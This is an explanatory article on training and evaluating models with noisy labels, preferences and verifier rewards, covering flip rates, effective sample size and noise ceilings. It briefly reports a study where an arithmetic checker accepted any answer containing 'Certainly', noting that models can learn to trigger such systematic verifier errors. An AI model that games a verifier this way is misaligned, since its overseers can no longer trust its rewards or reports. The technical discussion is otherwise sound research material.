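# Learning from very noisy supervision: when it helps and when it harms

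## What is noisy supervision?

Noisy supervision is training data in which the targets often differ from what the designer wants the model to learn. A target is whatever training pushes the model towards: a label such as "spam", a person's choice between two answers, or a reward of 1 or 0 from a program that checks the model's output. A clean label is a target that is correct by the designer's standard. Few large datasets contain only clean labels, and some of the signals AI developers rely on most are wrong a fifth or a third of the time.

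Human preferences are a good example of noisy supervision. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), paid participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). The rate was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

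Suppose each rater has a settled preference and reports the opposite with a fixed probability η, the flip rate. Two reports then match with probability (1 − η)² + η², which is 68% when η is 0.2. By this estimate, the raters named the wrong answer about one time in five, and about three times in ten when their preference was slight. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds. A retest also cannot detect consistent errors. For example, a rater who always favours the longer answer, good or bad, would repeat every choice and score 100%.

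### Kinds of error

Theorists classify errors by what affects the probability that a target is wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the standard models for labels with two classes. In the simplest, every label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half. For example, a worker sorting photographs of cats and dogs might press the wrong key on one photograph in ten, regardless of what it shows.

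The flip rate may also depend on the true class. A radiologist might miss 30% of tumours but raise a false alarm on only 2% of healthy scans. The flip rate may instead depend on the input. For example, annotators label a small fluffy dog photographed at dusk as a "cat" far more often than a Labrador in daylight. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats input-dependent flips as the more realistic model of annotators' mistakes. They are also harder to analyse, and the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most methods at the time dealt only with noise that doesn't depend on the input.

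A systematic error recurs whenever the input or output has a particular property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built several such errors into a program that marks arithmetic answers. One version accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". Another accepted wrong answers close enough to the right number, and a third rejected correct answers in a particular format.

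An error counts as random if, given the true answer, it does not depend on the input or on the model's output. Label flips at a constant rate are random, and so are flips whose rate depends only on the true class. The cause of the error does not matter. For example, a rater who grows careless in the afternoon still makes random errors if the afternoon's questions are no different from the morning's.

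Flips that depend on the input fail the test, but some do much more harm than others. As long as the flip rate stays below one half for every kind of input, the correct label is still the more common one everywhere. If the rate passes one half for some kind of input, the wrong label becomes more common there, and a model that fits those examples well has learned the wrong answer. Diochnos gives pseudo-labels as a case where this can happen. These are labels that a previously trained model assigns to new data, and they repeat that model's consistent errors.

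The distinction between random and systematic errors matters even more when a model learns from its own outputs. Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors keep the same rate throughout training, whereas the rate of a systematic error can rise or fall because the model may learn to trigger or avoid it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Take n measurements of the same quantity. Each is off by an amount b on average, and each also scatters independently around that average with variance σ². The expected squared error of their mean is

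b² + σ²/n

The first term comes from bias and stays the same however many measurements there are, while the second comes from variance and shrinks towards zero as measurements are added. With b = 0.5 and σ = 2, the expected squared error is 4.25 for one measurement, 0.29 for a hundred and 0.25 for ten thousand. The last 9,900 measurements reduce the error by only about 0.04 because the first hundred have already removed almost all of the variance term.

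Votes behave the same way. If raters independently pick the worse of two answers a third of the time, a majority of three raters is right 74% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 88% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost always right. If the raters all favour the longer answer and it is worse, a majority of 101 is still wrong, and the larger vote only makes the result look more certain.

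A model in training rarely sees many labels for the same input, so the averaging happens across inputs. Thousands of dog photographs, each with a single label, all adjust the same parameters. Unrelated labeling mistakes push those parameters in different directions, so their effects tend to cancel out. Mistakes that share a property push in the same direction each time, and the model can learn that property like any other regularity in the data.

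Class-dependent flips are random by the definition above, but like systematic errors, they do not cancel completely. Suppose 60% of scans of a certain type show a tumour. The radiologist who misses 30% of tumours and raises false alarms on 2% of healthy scans will label only about 43% of those scans as tumours, so a model trained on the labels will answer "healthy" when "tumour" is more likely to be correct. More data will not fix this, but anyone who knows the two error rates can, in this case by lowering the threshold for answering "tumour" from 50% to 36%. Systematic errors are seldom this easy to correct, because doing so requires knowing which inputs they affect.

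### Measuring the strength of a signal

The usual measure of noise in a numerical target is the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance due to what the model is meant to learn divided by the variance due to everything else. If the true quality of a set of essays has variance 1, and the marker's mood and handwriting preferences add variance 4, the ratio is 0.25 and a fifth of the variance in marks reflects quality. The ratio does not distinguish noise that may average out over many essays, such as the marker's mood, from noise that will not, such as a dislike of bad handwriting.

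For a binary label the counterpart is the margin above chance, 1 − 2η. Write the true label as +1 or −1. A label that flips with probability η then has an average value of (1 − 2η) times the truth. The sign survives and the size shrinks. When the two classes are equally common, the variance splits into a signal part, (1 − 2η)², and a noise part, 4η(1 − η), which gives a signal-to-noise ratio for labels as well:

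| Flip rate η | Margin 1 − 2η | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Because the margin is squared, the amount of data needed climbs steeply as η approaches one half. When the two classes have different flip rates, the margin is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. For a program that hands out rewards, this quantity is called Youden's J. Separately, errors in test labels create a noise ceiling, which is the highest score that even a perfect model could get.

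### How a target changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that some tokens become more probable and others less. Most of the training discussed here uses one of three methods, and a wrong target has a different effect in each.

In supervised fine-tuning, the target is a complete answer, often written by a person or a stronger model. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens of that answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Each training step lowers the loss, which makes the target answer more probable whether it is right or wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that models can recover from some noise at this stage if further stages of training follow.

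In preference training, developers first use raters' comparisons of answers to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score r. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the step is largest when the current scores contradict the rater, so a single flipped label on an obvious pair gives a strong push in the wrong direction. Over many comparisons, the pushes balance and the gap between the scores settles. If raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, the gap settles near log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. If they do so two times in three, it settles near 0.7. The better answer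 scores higher in both cases, but by less when the labels are noisier. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, including any that score highly because of a quirk in the raters' choices.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. For example, if the question is "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", a program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests. Whatever decides the reward is called the verifier. A wrong output that earns a reward is a false positive, and a correct output that earns none is a false negative.

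The commonest algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

The update makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose that one answer in a group of four is correct. If the verifier makes no mistakes, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If the verifier also rewards one of the wrong answers (a false positive), both rewarded answers get an advantage of 1 and the other two get −1. The correct answer then gets a smaller push than before, and the rewarded wrong answer gets the same push. If the verifier instead rejects the correct answer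 (a false negative), all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Where noisy targets come from

Most real sources mix the two kinds of error, so the classification below is about which kind dominates.

| Source | Typical error | Mostly random or systematic? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | Slips, guesses, uneven skill | Random, less so on hard inputs | Cheap |
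| Expert labels, such as diagnoses | Mistakes on borderline cases | Systematic: depends on the input | Expensive |
| Human preferences | Inconsistent choices; a liking for length or flattery | Both | Expensive at scale |
| Answer-checking programs | Refusal of correct answers in unusual formats | Systematic | Nearly free |
| Answer keys | Wrong or incomplete reference answers | Systematic: fixed for each question | Cheap to use, expensive to audit |
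| Software tests | Acceptance of faulty programs | Systematic | Cheap to run, expensive to complete |
| Judgements by other models | Acceptance of wrong answers; shared tastes | Systematic | Cheaper than people |
| Brain recordings | Scanner noise, wandering attention | Mostly random, and large | Expensive |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected error rates for programs and model judges from 58 studies. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. Software tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a fuller set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Answer keys have errors too, including 11% of the reference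 solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark.

The cost of collecting human preferences is easy to underestimate. A judgement in the memory study cost less than a dollar in wages, but Lambert puts a *small* contract with a data vendor at around 500,000 dollars for six weeks of deliveries. Developers also need fresh comparisons as the model changes, because comparisons of its own recent answers work best. Dismissing a few careless raters doesn't solve the problem of noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers varied within a single theme, relative to random answering. Most raters were more consistent than random, and their inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad raters to remove. Lambert also lists biases that raters share, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and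 answers that agree with the user.

Agreement among model judges is weak evidence that they are accurate, since judges with the same bias will also agree. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, while language models agreed with one another on more than 90%. A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a panel of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Its margin above chance, the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, a margin of 0.90.

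In the memory study, a language model with access to participants' personal details predicted their choices only 59.6% of the time, even on pairs where they had a strong preference. Much of the disagreement was in one direction, with automatic judges picking the personalised answer substantially more often than the participants did. Collecting more labels would average out the inconsistent humans' changes of mind, but it would not remove the automatic judges' preference for personalised answers.

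## How many noisy labels is one clean label worth?

If each binary label flips with probability η, regardless of the input, one clean label carries about as much information as 1/(1 − 2η)² noisy labels. That is about 6 labels when η is 0.3 and 100 when η is 0.45. This is because random flips shrink the measured differences in accuracy between classifiers without changing their ranking, and smaller differences take more data to detect.

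### Why random flips preserve the ranking

Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer on a share e of inputs. A noisy label contradicts it if the classifier is wrong and the label is correct, which has probability e(1 − η), or if the classifier is right and the label has flipped, which has probability (1 − e)η. If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. The error measured on noisy labels is therefore

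noisy error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e

As long as η is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error also has a lower expected noisy error. For example, if labels flip 30% of the time, two spam filters with true errors of 5% and 15% have expected noisy errors of 32% and 36%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, but the better filter still has the lower error. Diochnos points out that this ranking holds even if none of the available classifiers is perfect.

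If one of the candidates is perfect, its noisy error is exactly the flip rate, η. With enough data, the designer can then estimate η from the lowest noisy error among the candidates, without any clean labels. If even the best candidate makes mistakes, this estimate is too high.

The ranking is less reliable when the flip rate depends on the input. Under Massart noise, the flip rate η(x) can vary across inputs but stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. A mistake on input x counts in the noisy error with weight 1 − 2η(x), so mistakes count for less where labels are noisier. Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of inputs, all of them hard cases where labels flip 45% of the time. Those mistakes add one percentage point to its noisy error. Another classifier errs on only 4% of inputs, all of them easy cases with perfect labels, and its mistakes add four points, so it ranks lower on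 noisy labels even though it is more accurate. A perfect classifier would still rank above both, because every mistake adds to the noisy error.

Errors in the inputs themselves are far more dangerous than random errors in the labels. Suppose two classifiers disagree only about one rare kind of input, which makes up 5% of the data. An adversary who can replace 4.8% of the examples can make that input appear with the wrong label as often as with the right one. The learner then cannot tell which classifier is correct, however much data it has. Diochnos gives a general limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the share of such malicious examples a learner can tolerate if it must guarantee an error below ε, whereas it can tolerate random flips in almost half of the labels.

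### Effective sample size

To choose between two classifiers, a learner needs only the inputs on which they disagree. Score each label +1 if it supports classifier A and −1 if it supports classifier B, and suppose that the average score on clean labels is g. Random flips reduce the average to (1 − 2η)g. If g is small, the individual scores have a variance close to 1 with or without flips, so the average of n scores has a standard error of about 1/√n in both cases. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is then

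(1 − 2η) × g × √n

Clean labels would give the same ratio with a sample of n(1 − 2η)², which is the effective sample size.

| Flip rate η | Effective share (1 − 2η)² | Noisy labels per clean label | Capacity per label, in bits | Noisy labels per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0072 | 138 |

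In the memory study, the retest suggested a flip rate of about 0.2 overall and 0.3 where the rater's preference was slight. If those flips are random, one clean comparison is worth about three ordinary comparisons, or about six where the preference was slight.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, get the same factor from a training loss that corrects for the flips. The standard correction replaces the loss for an observed label with

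[(1 − η) × loss for the observed label − η × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2η)

This equals the loss on the clean label when averaged over the flips. But dividing by 1 − 2η increases the variance between examples in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

For at least one kind of model, every method needs these extra labels. In *Revisiting Perceptron*, Yan and Zhang (2017) studied linear classifiers in d dimensions under Massart noise, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a learner that chooses which inputs to have labelled. They proved that any method needs on the order of d/(1 − 2η)² × ln(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε, where η is the highest flip rate. They also gave an efficient algorithm that comes close to that number.

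The formula applies only when the label flips are independent of one another and of the input, and when the learner is limited by a lack of data. If the model is too simple to represent the right answer, extra labels won't help, whether they are clean or noisy.

The formula also assumes that clean labels leave some doubt about which classifier is better. If one of the two is perfect, a single clean label on an input where they disagree is enough to identify it, but a single noisy label is not. A clean label can then be worth up to twice as many noisy labels as the table shows.

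Annotators usually have different flip rates, so it helps to know who labelled what. Suppose half of the labels come from a perfect annotator and half from one with a flip rate of 0.4. A learner who cannot tell them apart faces an average flip rate of 0.2, and each label is worth 0.36 of a clean one. A learner who knows the source can give the first annotator's labels more weight, which raises the average worth to (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, propose a way to find the good annotators without an answer key. Many workers label a small set of examples, and the workers who agree most with the majority votes label everything else. A majority vote of n workers is wrong with probability at most 2e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2). This bound depends on the same factor, (1 − 2η)², that determines a label's worth, so relabelling old examples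 has no obvious advantage over labelling new ones.

### A check from information theory

Information theory gives an independent estimate. Treat the annotator as a noisy channel that receives the true label and transmits a possibly flipped one. The most information that such a channel can carry is 1 − H(η) bits per label, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

H is the entropy of a label flip, meaning the uncertainty about whether a label has flipped. It is 0 when labels never flip and 1 when they flip half the time.

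A clean binary label carries at most one bit. To pick out one classifier from about a million (2²⁰), a learner needs 20 bits, so it needs at least 20 clean labels. If each label is flipped with probability η = 0.4, it carries at most 0.029 bits, and the minimum rises to about 690 labels. This minimum applies to any method, however much computation it uses.

The capacity always lies between 0.72 and 1 times (1 − 2η)², so the two estimates never differ by more than about 39%. They can differ because the effective sample size measures the precision of an average, while capacity limits the total information that labels can carry, however well the inputs are chosen.

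### Noise in numerical targets

When the target is a number, noise usually has a different effect. A flip shrinks the average label towards zero, whereas a random measurement error leaves the average target where it was and adds to the variance. Subramanyam and colleagues use the standard result for Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, in which the information in each observation is proportional to 1 over its noise variance. If clean targets already vary around the model's best prediction with variance σ₀², and measurement adds independent noise with variance σ², the effective sample size is

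n × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

The harm from measurement error therefore depends on how predictable the target is. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from age and weight, and even perfect readings would scatter around its best prediction with a standard deviation of 15 points. A cuff with a standard error of 5 points reduces the effective sample size by only 10%, since 225/(225 + 25) = 0.9. If the inputs instead predicted blood pressure with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same cuff would reduce the effective sample size by 96%.

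### A guarantee for many classifiers at once

A real learner chooses among a large number of classifiers, and with so many candidates a bad one may look good by luck. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved how many noisy labels are enough to prevent this. Let N be the number of candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect, and let η_max be a known upper limit on the flip rate, below one half. If the learner picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels, its true error will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ provided that the number of labels is at least

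2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_max)²)

The proof uses the ranking result. A perfect classifier has a noisy error of η, and a classifier with a true error of ε or more has a noisy error of at least η + (1 − 2η)ε, so the gap between them is at least (1 − 2η)ε. If every candidate's noisy error is measured to within half of that gap, no classifier with a true error of ε or more can rank first. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the measurement for one candidate is off by more than this. Multiplying that bound by N bounds the chance that any of the N measurements is, and solving for the sample size gives the formula.

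With a million candidates, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 88,000 labels at η_max = 0.3 and 1.4 million at η_max = 0.45. The number of candidates, N, matters much less than the noise because it appears inside a logarithm. Increasing N from a million to a trillion less than doubles the number of labels required.

These worst-case guarantees are often loose. Heinecke and Reyzin cite a version that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², a large difference when the target error is small. It also covers infinite families of classifiers by replacing ln N with the VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Both versions contain the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

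### More than two classes

With more than two classes, learning can survive a majority of wrong labels. Suppose that there are K classes, a label is wrong with probability α, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other K − 1 classes. The correct class then appears with probability 1 − α and each wrong class with probability α/(K − 1). The correct class remains the most common as long as

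α < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes, the threshold is 90%. If 80% of labels are wrong, the correct class still gets 20% of all labels, and each of the other nine gets about 9%.

The same holds for inputs whose true class is uncertain. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that evenly spread errors change each class's true probability p to p × (1 − αK/(K − 1)) + α/(K − 1). Below the threshold, this new probability rises with p, so the classes stay in the same order from most to least likely. In the paper's neural network simulations, accuracy also fell slowly up to the threshold.

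With ten equally common classes, a clean label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, while a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.064 bits, so one clean label is worth about 50 noisy ones.

The threshold also depends on the errors being spread evenly across the wrong classes. If annotators who mislabel a photograph always choose the same wrong class, that class overtakes the correct one once more than half of the labels are wrong, no matter how many other classes exist.

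### Relative signal strength

Human errors are seldom evenly spread, so one flip rate can't describe them. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure noise separately for each input. Let p₁ to p_K be the true probabilities of the K classes for some input, and q₁ to q_K the probabilities that a noisy label names each of them. The relative signal strength of the input is the smallest value, over all classes j, of

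(largest q − qⱼ) / (largest p − pⱼ)

The denominator is the most likely class's lead over class j in the clean labels, and the numerator is the lead that remains in the noisy labels. Taking the minimum picks out the class j against which noise has reduced the lead by the largest fraction.

One of their examples has three classes, say dog, fox and wolf. The photograph certainly shows a fox, so the true probabilities are 0, 1 and 0. Annotators call it a dog 30% of the time, a fox 60% and a wolf 10%. The fox's lead over the dog falls from 1 to 0.3 and its lead over the wolf falls from 1 to 0.5, so the relative signal strength is 0.3, the smaller of the two. The strength is 0 whenever the most likely noisy label is wrong, even if the annotators are perfectly consistent, as they would be if they always called the fox a wolf.

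Relative signal strength also disregards errors that don't affect the decision. Suppose the true probabilities are 5%, 70% and 25%. One set of annotators swaps the two less likely classes, giving 25%, 70% and 5%. Another gives 10%, 60% and 30%, which is closer to the truth by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions. But the first set has a slightly higher relative signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67, because it keeps more of the winning class's lead.

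Zhu and colleagues used this measure to prove a limit on what any method can guarantee. Suppose that a share w of inputs has a signal strength of κ or less, and the rest have more. For any learning method trained on n noisy labels, there is some problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at least

w × (K − 1)/K + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant.

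The term c/(κ√n) is the error due to limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. Halving the signal strength κ quadruples the number of labels the learner needs to reach the same error. For binary labels with a constant flip rate η, κ can be as high as 1 − 2η. At that maximum, the term becomes c/√(n(1 − 2η)²), where n(1 − 2η)² is again the effective sample size.

The term w × (K − 1)/K doesn't contain n, so no amount of data reduces it. In the worst case, the noisy labels for those inputs carry no information about the correct class, and a learner can do no better than guess among K classes. With ten classes and w = 4%, the permanent loss is 3.6 percentage points. Where the signal is weak but still positive, more data eventually helps. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the loss that remains with unlimited data comes only from inputs whose most likely noisy label is wrong.

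That share may be small even when the overall error rate is high. Zhu and colleagues estimated it for the noisiest labels in CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs in ten classes labelled by ordinary people. About 40% of those labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy labels, then compared their probabilities for each class. They concluded that the most likely noisy label is probably wrong for at most 4% of photographs. The estimate relies on the two classifiers' probabilities being accurate, but it suggests that correct labels would outvote most human mistakes on this task.

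### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

The simplest way to train on noisy labels is to treat them as clean and choose the classifier that disagrees with the fewest. Zhu and colleagues proved that this method's expected excess error is at most w plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the model's flexibility. The method therefore comes close to the limit for any method. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best classifier for the noisy labels.

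With enough data, a learner that ignores the noise predicts the most common noisy label for each kind of input. That label is correct wherever the signal strength is positive and wrong wherever it is zero, but no method can identify the zero-strength inputs from the same labels alone. Guessing at random on those inputs would do slightly better in the worst case, which explains the small difference between w and w × (K − 1)/K.

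Noise correction can still help, because the guarantee covers the worst problem consistent with a given w and κ, and a designer who knows more than w and κ can rule out many of the problems consistent with them. For example, knowing the two error rates of the radiologist in the previous section is enough to correct the decision threshold. Priebe and colleagues conjecture that, for noise in general, methods that estimate its structure from the data will outperform methods that ignore it.

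### When the data suffice but the computation does not

The guarantees above assume that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest disagreements. For some problems, no known algorithm can do this in a reasonable time. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Each input is a string of n random bits. Its label is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of positions and 0 otherwise, and each label then flips with probability η.

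The problem is easy when no labels are flipped. Each example gives an equation about which positions belong to the subset, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel the unknowns one at a time. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough.

Now let n be 500 and η be 0.1. A wrong subset predicts the true label for exactly half of all inputs, so it is easy to tell from the right one. By the argument in Angluin and Laird's proof, about 4,400 examples are enough to identify the secret with 95% confidence. But the obvious way to use them is to test all 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, which no computer could do.

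Gaussian elimination fails because adding equations also combines their errors. If each equation is wrong with probability η, the probability that a sum of k equations is right exceeds the probability that it is wrong by only (1 − 2η)^k. With η = 0.1, this margin is about 0.01 for a sum of 20 equations, and it takes about 7,500 such independent sums to match one clean equation. Elimination with 500 unknowns can add hundreds of equations together, which leaves almost pure noise.

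Most known methods for handling random flips also fail. They use examples only to estimate averages, such as how often a feature occurs together with a label, and *On Learning Finite-State Quantum Sources* (2009) notes that such methods cannot learn parities. The averages contain no partial clues, because a learner that has identified all but one of the secret positions still predicts the label no better than chance.

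In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003), Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method than testing every subset. It adds together examples that match on a whole block of bits, which cancels the block in one step, so fewer errors accumulate. Such matches are rare, and the data and time it needs both grow roughly as 2^(n/log n), which is still impractical for large n. Knowing that the secret subset has only k positions helps, but *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that the exponent in the best running time still grows in proportion to k.

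Cryptographers rely on this difficulty. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta et al., 2026) describes it as a foundational assumption of the field, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Nobody has proved this, and AI systems overturned two comparable assumptions later in the year. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles. The new algorithm is still not polynomial, and a method with that general kind of running time was already known for noisy parities. In November, an AI system found a much faster quantum algorithm for structured versions of learning with errors, a relative of the parity problem that uses larger numbers in place of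 bits (Aaronson, *Now It Can Be Told*, 2026). That algorithm is impractical even on a large quantum computer, and it exploits a structure that random parities lack.

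## What limit does noise put on measured performance?

Noise in test labels limits the score a model can get, but not how good the model can become. If a quarter of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, a perfect model scores only 75%. What a model can learn depends on its training labels, where random flips are often less of an obstacle. With enough data, the model may become almost perfect and can even be more accurate than whoever labelled the data. It would still score about 75% on the noisy test, but nearly 100% once someone corrected the test labels.

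### Right-or-wrong labels

Let a be the model's true accuracy and η the flip rate of the test labels. Rewritten for accuracy, the previous section's formula for noisy error becomes

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

With η = 0.25, a perfect model scores 75% and a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 72.5%. Anyone who knows η can work back to the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η)

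A measured accuracy of 70% then means a true accuracy of 90%. The correction also magnifies chance variation. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error grows from about 1.4 points to 2.9.

When the answer is a number or a formula instead of a choice between two options, a wrong answer hardly ever matches a wrong answer key, so the measured score is roughly the true accuracy times the share of answer keys that are correct.

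### Numerical targets

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from the quantity of interest. If the true values have variance V and the errors have variance E, reliability equals V/(V + E). Researchers can estimate it by measuring each item twice, because the correlation between the two rounds equals the reliability if the errors are independent.

A perfect model can correlate with one round of noisy measurements more strongly than a second round does. Noise in one of two variables multiplies their correlation by √(V/(V + E)), where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the noise. Two rounds of measurement are both noisy, so the factor applies twice and their correlation is V/(V + E), which is the reliability. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so the factor applies only once, and the highest attainable correlation is the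 square root of the reliability. Neuroscientists use the same rule for models that predict brain recordings.

Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The ceiling was therefore 0.37 for single ratings and about 0.74 for averages of 7.4 ratings per image. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.125 with single ratings and 0.262 with the averages. The second correlation is about twice the first, but each is only about a third of its ceiling, so noise explains only part of the shortfall.

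*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that getting audio preference ratings of moderate reliability triples the cost of annotation, and that good reliability costs nine times as much. If "moderate" and "good" refer to the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, both figures are consistent with a single-rating reliability of about 0.25. Tripling the spending would then raise the ceiling on measured performance from 0.5 to 0.71, and spending nine times as much would raise it to 0.87.

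### Working backwards from agreement

Test designers seldom know the flip rate, but they can estimate it by giving the same items to two raters. The agreement rate is again (1 − η)² + η², and solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two independent raters agree 73% of the time, each errs about 16% of the time, so a perfect model would agree with either rater about 84% of the time. A model that agrees with people more often than they agree with one another is therefore not necessarily suspect.

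This calculation assumes that every item has the same flip rate. If instead half of the items are obvious and raters label the other half at random, two raters agree 75% of the time, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But a perfect model would match all the obvious labels and half of the others, so the true ceiling is 75%. As long as errors are independent and no item's flip rate exceeds one half, the true ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's answer.

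The table applies these bounds to three collections of human choices. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) covers preferences between pieces of music, and *ReFigBench* (2026) covers preferences between AI reconstructions of scientific figures. The third comes from the memory study, which included a retest after three days.

| Choices | Agreement | Possible ceiling | Automatic judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
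| Music: fit to the instructions | 75.0% | 75–85% | 74% |
| Music: musical quality | 75.2% | 75–85% | 78% |
| Scientific figures | 59.1% | 59–71% | 72.4% |
| Chatbot answers, strong preferences only | 73.9% | 74–85% | 59.6% |

Noise might explain all of the model's misses on musical quality, but if the ceiling is really 85%, the model is wrong roughly 10% of the time. The judge of chatbot answers scores 14 points below even the lower bound, so something other than noise probably causes much of its shortfall. The judge of figures scores slightly above the upper bound, but only 154 pairs had more than one rater. Given sampling error alone, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 67%, and the upper bound could be as high as 79%.

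Split votes make the ceiling especially uncertain. In *TASTE* (2026), five raters voted on each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, and on average 74.1% sided with the majority. One of the paper's ceilings treats every 3–2 split as a coin toss, which makes any accuracy above 78% suspect. If the splits instead arose because each rater had a constant 31% chance of picking the wrong design by mistake, average agreement would be the same, but a perfect model would match the majority about 82% of the time.

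### Shared errors and differences of taste

Raters who share a bias agree even when they are wrong, so the formula underestimates the flip rate. Models can also learn shared errors and score above the ceiling, as has happened with RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of its labels are wrong, so a perfect model would score about 89.5%. But one published model scored 98.8%, which is possible only if it reproduced about nine in ten of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can recall the label, right or wrong, instead of classifying the page by its content.

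A score above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats such a score as evidence of a leaked test set, a mismatched procedure or a badly estimated ceiling, and never as superhuman performance. It also uses one group of annotators to estimate the ceiling and a separate group to grade the model, because a ceiling estimated from the grading labels would partly fit the noise in those labels.

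The calculation can also mislead when people's tastes differ. Suppose 80% of people always prefer a short answer and 20% always prefer a long one. Two random people agree 68% of the time, from which the formula gives a flip rate of 0.2 and a ceiling of 80%. That is the best score for a model without information about who is asking, but a model given each person's taste could score 100%, because none of the disagreement comes from mistakes. Asking the same people twice would distinguish taste from error, since these people would repeat every choice.

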